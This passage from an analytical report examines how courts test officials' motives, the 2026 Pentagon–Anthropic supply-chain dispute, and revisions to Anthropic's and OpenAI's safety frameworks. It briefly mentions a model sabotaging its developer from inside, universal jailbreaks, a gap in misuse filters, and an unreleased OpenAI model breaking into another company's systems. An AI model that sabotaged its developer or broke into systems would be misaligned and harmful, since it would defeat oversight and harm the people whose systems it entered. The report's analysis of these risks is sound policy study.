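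Five justices concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". A different majority held in the same case that the evidence could have supported asking the question, so Ross lost because of his explanation, not because the decision was unreasonable. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an adequately explained decision only because it doubted the agency's sincerity. Under the majority's ruling, officials may still arrive with a preference, look for support for it, and have political reasons they don't mention, so most decisions made from mixed motives remain lawful. Ross could have tried again with an honest reason, but the census forms had to go to the printer and the government gave up.

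The most recent case shows how hard it is to prove that an agency changed its position at all. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had applied a stricter standard of evidence than it had told applicants to expect. The Supreme Court first asked whether the agency had changed its policy, and only then whether it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons. On the scientific evidence, the companies lost on the first question because the agency's guidance had been too noncommittal for its later decisions to contradict. The agency had also failed to read applicants' marketing plans after calling them critical, and the justices sent that issue back to a lower court to decide whether the error mattered.

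The ruling gives agencies a reason to write vaguely. Companies have the same reason, because a safety framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards leaves critics with little to compare a later version against.

### What judges count as evidence

Judges normally work from the administrative record, the documents the agency considered when it made its decision. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they have upheld a decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend it with reasons they think of later. In 2017, for example, the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would end a programme protecting people who had come to the United States illegally as children. A judge found its explanation inadequate, and a new secretary wrote a memo with additional reasons. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to consider the additional reasons. The department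 could elaborate on its original reasons, but to rely on new ones it had to make a new decision.

Judges also presume that officials have done their jobs properly, and they rarely question officials about their private motives. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a challenger who wants to question officials about their thinking must generally make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Challengers may also need evidence of bad faith to get internal messages, which are often the best evidence of it. The census challengers overcame this problem when the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record.

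Once judges do examine motive, they look at the order of events, since an analysis written after a decision can't have caused it. They check whether officials skipped required steps, especially steps that would have involved someone with no stake in the result. They compare the explanations officials gave at different times. They also look for messages and actions that make little sense if the officials believed what they wrote. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. In a real emergency, for example, officials may act first and write up their reasons afterwards.

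### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

All of this evidence came up in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The facts here come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

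In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company and forbade military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

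The government gave its reasons for this reversed risk determination in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms restricted the military beyond what the law required and gave the company an "operational veto". According to the memo, Anthropic had also demanded an approval role in operations, used the negotiations for publicity, become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. Michael added that AI models are opaque, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. In court the government argued that judges should defer to its predictions about national security. It said that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the government's terms without speaking publicly, and that it would not have continued negotiating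 after Amodei's public statements if speech had been the problem.

The department had in fact made two designations under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
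| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

### The ruling against the government

The California court found that the stated reasons appeared pretextual. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael wrote the analysis the following Monday, and the designation came the next day. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reconsider a policy even though it already preferred a particular outcome. Lin noted that the agency in that case had taken six weeks, which left time for real reconsideration.

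The department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. His office said it had taken over this work in a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the regulation. The law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to tell Congress which alternatives the department had considered. He stated that none was reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any alternative.

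The explanation changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Michael's next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model and that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

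Some of the government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The email was outside the administrative record, but Lin admitted it as evidence of bad faith while saying that the ruling did not depend on it. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

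Anthropic won its Administrative Procedure Act, due process and free-speech claims, but lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The test for the free-speech claim closely resembles the definition of a motivated revision. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them, not just that it could have. The government failed, partly because it had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that were true, accepting the contract terms would not have removed the supposed danger, so Anthropic's refusal could not fully explain the designation.

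The government might have avoided this scrutiny under Section 3252, which bars court review of certain actions when officials limit disclosure of a designation. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar, but the government ultimately filed its whole record publicly.

### The ruling for the government

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing their work. A dispute about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a fair chance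 to respond. It rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the decision "a spectacular overreach", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas had said at the same hearing that it didn't really matter whether the judges focused on the model in use or the one the military would need three months later, because AI would be totally different by then. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

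The difference in the laws explains part of the disagreement. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company might "manipulate" a product by openly training its model to refuse certain work, without being an adversary planning sabotage. The California court was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were broader and contained most of the insults. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

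But the judges also disagreed about the facts. According to the California court, one refusal of government work happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to the military operation. The courts differed on procedure too. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

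The timing does not show which motive was stronger. The punishment came one day after Amodei's statement, which looks like retaliation, but that day was also the deadline Hegseth had set two days before the statement. The insults and the breadth of the bans are better evidence of retaliation. The continuing negotiations fit either motive, since officials may have wanted both to punish the company and to get the contract term. They fit much less well with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software, so that explanation is the weakest of the three.

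The D.C. Circuit's ruling still leaves room for an honest change of mind. A supplier's refusal can be evidence about how it will train its next model, particularly if the customer can't see inside the model. But the restrictions were two years old, the military tests each model before using it, and Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department learned little about Claude's technology between the clearance and the designation, and most of what changed was its own demand.

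Both rulings stood in late November 2026. The California ruling covers the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, while the D.C. Circuit's lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, and that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed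 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What carries over to companies

Companies have no general duty to record why they changed a threshold, and no court reviews the change under these rules. Outsiders can still ask the questions judges ask. For Heron, the invented model whose developer removed 12 leaked test questions, they could ask whether the search for leaks began before or after the first score came in. They could also ask whether the person who ordered the search was responsible for the launch date, as Michael was for the contract, and whether anyone had considered replacing the leaked questions and running the test again.

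The demands in *Fox* are also reasonable for a company. It should admit that it has changed a threshold and address its earlier findings. If it once called a capability too dangerous to release without certain safeguards and now releases it without them, it should say whether it now thinks the danger is smaller or has decided to accept more danger.

The courts' bar on reasons offered after a decision carries over to AI companies' threshold changes only in a weaker form. A company can defend a change with an argument it thought of afterwards, and that argument may be correct, but it is poor evidence of why the company made the change. Reasons written down before the decision therefore deserve more weight.

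Outsiders have no power to see a company's internal records. Ross's explanation for the census question was adequate on paper, and it failed only when people could compare it with internal documents. A company can publish an equally careful explanation and keep its emails private. Its silence is also harder to interpret. An agency that gives no reason will usually lose in court, but a company that gives none may be protecting trade secrets or withholding details that would help an attacker.

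Companies also shouldn't get the deference that judges give to officials. Judges presume regularity partly because officials have legal duties and answer to elected politicians. Rehnquist's argument about elections doesn't apply to companies either. Voters can choose a government that tolerates more risk, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote on who runs the company that built it.

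Even with the full file, a court often needs a rule about who must prove what. In the California case, the government had to show that it would have acted even without the forbidden motive, and it lost because it couldn't. If Anthropic had instead had to prove that the government wouldn't have acted without that motive, the court might have reached a different result from the same documents. No such rule exists for a company's safety framework. It can be true both that the company hasn't shown it would have loosened the threshold without an upcoming launch and that nobody has shown it wouldn't have.

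## Why did Anthropic change its thresholds, and do its reasons hold up?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Its threshold changes are probably better documented than any other AI company's. The policy ends with a change log that gives reasons for most changes, and for five versions the company also publishes a "redline", a marked-up copy showing what it added and removed. The largest rewrite, version 3.0 of February 2026, has no redline, and its log entry mainly refers readers to a separate announcement.

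Until that rewrite, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger filters against misuse and security against theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

### The smaller changes

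| Version | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months, or sooner after a large jump in capability | Teams were running frequent tests instead of good ones | The latest tests had run three days late; an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a week later |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided needs stricter safeguards | Such a model needs more tests and faster preparation | These abilities, at the levels first chosen, do not require ASL-3 | As above |
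| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | The first ASL-3 model was seven weeks away |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons: the model significantly helps expert teams cause damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | The model replaces a scarce world-leading specialist; damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Anthropic raised $65 billion at about the same time and filed draft listing papers six days later |
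| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk report | At least 200 employees see it, and the rest see a lightly redacted one | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Five weeks after the draft listing papers |

The fundraising figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and the rules and reasons come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

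With version 2.0, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had run its tests three days late, replaced a specified test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer. In three of the four cases, it then changed the rule it had missed. It extended the testing interval, clarified the wording on replacing tests, and dropped the numerical buffer because nobody could yet predict one with confidence. A company that wanted to hide this pattern wouldn't have published the list, and missing a rule can be good evidence that the rule is badly designed. But a company that rewrites most of the rules it misses ends up with rules that describe what it already does.

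Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons in two opposing ways. It raised the level of help required, from "significantly help" to replacing a specialist so rare that there might be only hundreds, and it lowered the amount of damage required. Anthropic gave no more than a phrase of explanation, so an outsider can't tell which effect it wanted, or whether the change affected whether any model it was testing met the threshold.

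### Insiders and the first ASL-3 model

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

The footnote concerned employees who might steal a model's weights. Version 2.1 promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises controls only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from staff who have no access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, now counts as a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard.

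Unlike version 2.1, version 2.2 does not cover an engineer who can request two hours on a server that holds the weights and decides to copy them out of anger at the company. Both versions cover a receptionist who plugs an infected drive into an office computer, and neither covers an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited and trained. The main text of both versions lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would miss the change.

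Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the log. It argued that the danger from a model at the weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using it without safeguards, and that they are more likely to do so by finding a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on most requests) than by stealing the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. At the lower of the two thresholds for automated AI research, Anthropic said, the main danger is a model sabotaging the company from inside, and theft hardly matters.

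These arguments are reasonable but have gaps. If one insider published the weights, many people would have an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. The argument that jailbreaks are much more likely than theft would also excuse the company from guarding against criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers. And the log cites nothing that Anthropic learned after 31 March, when it published version 2.1 with the broader promise. The company may have found, while putting the controls in place, that it couldn't protect weights from people who need them for their jobs. That would have been a good reason to revise the standard, but Anthropic didn't give it in the log.

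Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed the stricter level, but it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A company interested only in avoiding expense could have treated the model as below the threshold, so the decision counts against the simplest explanation, that Anthropic was evading its own rules. It may still have weakened the standard once it had decided to apply it.

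An internal security assessment from before 14 May would largely settle whether the change relieved Anthropic of any obligation. If Anthropic already met the old wording, the change made no difference to what it had to do. If it did not, version 2.1 would have required it to put in place interim measures giving the same level of assurance or, if that wasn't possible, to keep the model off the market.

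### The end of the promise to pause

Version 2.2 kept the policy's best-known commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed since the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 specified that for ASL-3, if Anthropic could not provide the required protection and no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model, delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic also promised to specify the safeguards for each higher threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it.

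Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with two lists, one of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and one of stricter safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs. The company writes of the stricter safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in an announcement the same day. First, the old thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed thresholds, but the US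 government had instead given priority to competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. A report by the think tank RAND describes the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's underlying argument is about collective action. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stops and a less careful rival continues, the rival still builds the dangerous model, and Anthropic loses the revenue, frontier models and influence it uses for safety research and lobbying. The pause would then leave the world no safer and perhaps less safe. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

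The argument predates the commercial circumstances of 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended "escape clauses" in his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included one that let the company lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Because the old policy already addressed careless rivals, the change is easiest to judge by comparing what each version required in different situations. The table assumes that Anthropic has a model past the threshold for automated AI research and lacks the safeguards it considers adequate.

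| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close rivals can show strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A rival is crossing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, with the conditions above | No duty to delay |
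| Rivals are close and nobody can tell how safe they are | Pause | No duty to delay |

The third row fits the collective-action argument, and the two versions differ little there. The last row is where version 3.0 gives Anthropic more freedom. That situation is also likely to be common, since the company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. On this question, uncertainty no longer counts in favour of caution as it did under version 2.2, which required Anthropic to treat a model as above a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to wait if it cannot show that its rivals are far behind or well protected.

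Anthropic could reply that the old escape clause had the same weakness, since the company could use it only if it knew that a rival lacked equivalent safeguards, and it would rarely have known. It could also say that it would have been strange to promise an open-ended pause on the basis of ambiguous tests. Both points justify a better exception, but they don't show why the company had to give up the general rule.

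Critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the pause the one commitment that bound the company, and discusses its removal alongside the fundraising and the stock market filing that followed within months.

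In its defence, Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and version 2.2 let the board do so after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic made the change openly and before the commitment had come due. It also pointed out that it could have kept the promise on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, which outsiders would have found much harder to criticise. This is a good answer to the charge of deceit, but a weaker one to people who relied on the promise, because a general right to amend a policy isn't a warning that its central commitment may be dropped.

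In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it grades in public. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a risk report if it covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve. Version 3.2 later gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

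The reports have contained unwelcome news. The August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its misuse filters that it had not noticed at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits having wrongly doubted the value of these reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. Outsiders therefore know more than they did under version 2.2 about how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, but the company has promised less about what it will do.

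### When does AI research count as automated?

Anthropic has worded its threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research four different ways in fourteen months. Such models could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic also uses the threshold to define a "highly capable" model, so the wording helps determine when external review becomes compulsory and when the commitments about competitors apply.

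| Version | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | The effective computing power behind the world's best model grows in one year, or looks set to grow, by as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024: about 1,000-fold |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A single model could bring about, in one year, as much AI progress as two years brought at the 2018 to 2024 pace |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration |
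| 3.4, July 2026 | The first route is the same. On the second, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate ever observed without significant AI help, and the trend must seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration |

Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' growth into one. If models' effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate, not 18-fold. It is easier to count in threefold steps, with two steps a year at the normal rate and four at the doubled rate.

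Suppose the rate averaged 2 steps a year from 2018 to 2024, and the fastest sustained rate without AI help was 2.5. Suppose also that automation causes any speed-up and that the other conditions hold.

| Case | Rate without AI help | Actual rate | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1 | 2 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| AI more than doubles the expected rate | 2 | 4.5 | Met | Met | Not met |
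| AI doubles the fastest past rate | 2 | 5 | Met | Met | Met |

The first case is close to Anthropic's stated reason for version 3.4. Progress would halve without AI, perhaps because chips become scarce, but AI help keeps it steady at 2 steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) counts that as a doubling, even though the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway improvement and progress isn't speeding up. Version 3.4 restored the result that version 3.0 would have given in this case, so the July revision looks like the repair of a mistake made in April.

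Version 3.4 corrects the mistake but excludes more than it needs to. In the second case, AI really does accelerate progress, from a previous best of 2.5 steps to 4.5, but the case doesn't count because 4.5 is less than twice 2.5. Requiring only that progress be clearly faster than before would have excluded the slowdown case and still counted this one. Anthropic could reply that it wants to catch only dramatic acceleration, but it doesn't explain in the log why progress must also double relative to the second baseline.

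The company's accounts of version 3.1 also differ. On its web page, the company says that the updates did not significantly change the substance of the policy, and that readers had asked whether "doubling" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In the change log, it says that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". The change log is more accurate, because the new definition classifies the slowdown case differently.

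The new baseline makes it more important to judge what caused the speed-up in 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it was fairly confident that factors other than AI were responsible. The threshold rises to twice the 2025 rate if that faster period becomes the record for progress without AI help, but stays at twice an older, slower rate if AI caused the speed-up. Anthropic could therefore move the threshold a long way by changing its view of the cause, without changing the policy's wording.

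This mattered because the measured acceleration was so close to a factor of two that the choice of baseline could change the finding. In August Anthropic put it at less than two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products.

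### The November determination and the pause

Anthropic submitted confidential draft papers for a stock market listing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Zinner compared that filing with its two amendments. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, and it deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

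The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies the model) is dated one day before that last amendment. In it, Anthropic says that it does not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, because the card is about one model, whereas the filing rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy has allowed the company to use expectations since version 3.1. That rule makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in test results, so a company that waits for the results will act too late.

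A determination based on a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website two days later. Investors reading a long legal document could learn of the determination before people who track the safety policy.

The finding has smaller consequences than it might have had under the old policy. In version 2.2, the equivalent threshold required, at a minimum, security able to stop theft by hostile states. In version 3.4, it triggers Anthropic's own plan: ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development that other AI systems search for threats, systematic tests of Claude's values, and better internal attacks on its own safeguards. The plan does not include stopping development. The stricter commitments apply only if Anthropic has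 a "highly capable" model, and it is unclear whether it does, because it applied the threshold to a trend and not to a model. The commitment that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop", so that commitment may apply, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too.

The share sale gave Anthropic reasons to report meeting the threshold and reasons not to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. For such a business, meeting the threshold is a sign of danger but also good news for investors. Companies selling shares can also be liable for leaving out important facts, which is another reason to disclose. But a finding of danger invites regulation and demands to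 slow down. Slowing down would be expensive for a company with $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power, a figure from the filing's first amendment cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic did slow down, a decision Amodei announced in an essay. The press described it in two ways. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the next model, with no effect on models already on sale. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic has delayed its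 next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports a new 14-day waiting period before the company uses a new model to improve later ones.

Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and gave better security for model weights and better alignment as the reasons. Under the policy, the November finding by itself did not require a delay, and the essay presents the delay as a voluntary step that other companies should copy. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

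The pause complicates the argument for version 3.0. If stopping alone hands the lead to careless rivals, Anthropic should not have stopped, and if it could stop for six weeks, it could perhaps have kept some binding promise to pause. But a short, voluntary delay sets a company back much less than an open-ended one required by a rule, and Anthropic had said in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause. The cost to shareholders is also uncertain. Investors were trading the company's shares by then, and the shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also notes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, so the announcement may have been a response to that criticism.

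Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 remained current. The November finding and the pause had changed what the company did, but not its rules.

### Where the six tests disagree

| Test | Insiders (2.2) | Promise to pause (3.0) | Automated research (3.0 to 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Fails | Passes in part | Fails, but corrects an error |
| Fit | Fails | Fails | Passes in part |
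| Symmetry | No evidence | Passes in part | Passes in part |
| Cost | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Timing | Suspicious | Weak evidence | Somewhat suspicious |
| Direction | Looser | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure | Mixed |

Timing matters more than usual for the insider change because the old wording affected one launch. By the method used earlier for a single launch a year, a revision in the 30 days before that launch can multiply the odds that pressure caused it by up to 12. The real figure is lower, because companies tend to find problems in a security standard when they first have to apply it. If half of all honest corrections to ASL-3 would have come in that month, the multiplier is at most two. Still, none of the tests rules out pressure, and all the reasons in the log were available six weeks earlier. Pressure from the launch is the more likely explanation for the date, and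 quite possibly for the change itself. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have made the change anyway.

On the promise to pause, the new-evidence test and the fit test give different results. By February 2026, Anthropic had learned that tests could be inconclusive and that governments were slow to act. It already knew that one company would struggle to reach the highest safety levels alone, since it says it recognised this difficulty when it wrote the original policy, and version 2.2 cited the RAND report. None of the new evidence showed that the models were less dangerous. The change is a strategic revision, and Anthropic presented it as one. That makes a hidden reason less likely, but the company also had an obvious interest in believing the argument.

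The timing of version 3.0 is weak evidence of why Anthropic changed its thresholds. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. Crossing it would have required only ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written argument about misalignment, so no pause was imminent. Secretary Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum on the day the new policy came out, but it concerned military uses that the policy does not cover. The higher threshold had more demanding requirements, and less than nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic declared that the threshold that replaced it had been met. Anthropic says it wanted to act before reaching the higher levels, a statement that both critics and defenders of the change can cite.

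Anthropic partly passes the symmetry test, because its commitments on competitors would bind it again if its rivals became safer. But they would do so only if Anthropic had strong evidence about every close rival, which it may never have. The risk reports are a real burden, but they do not limit Anthropic's freedom to train and sell models, which is the suspected motive for the change.

The rewording of the research threshold is the change that reflects best on Anthropic, although it came during preparations for the share sale and shortly before a report that put the company just under the threshold. Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach in July, then announced in November that it had reached it, based on a forecast it could have kept private for longer. A company that had reworded the threshold to stay below it would probably not have done that. The evidence would be stronger if the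 announcement had bound Anthropic to more, but by November the company had dropped the old security requirement and the promise to pause, so crossing the threshold committed it to much less than it would have under version 2.2.

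## What changed in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and what reasons were given?

OpenAI has revised its framework much less often than Anthropic. It published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, replaced it with a second version in April 2025, and announced a further rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems. For Google DeepMind and xAI, the main evidence comes from SaferAI, which scores AI companies' safety frameworks.

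### What OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025

Under the second version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk of harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three capabilities qualify: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It decided that persuasion, which it had tracked under the first version, does not qualify.

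OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its deliberately high bar for severe harm. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It would deal with the rest through its rules on how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

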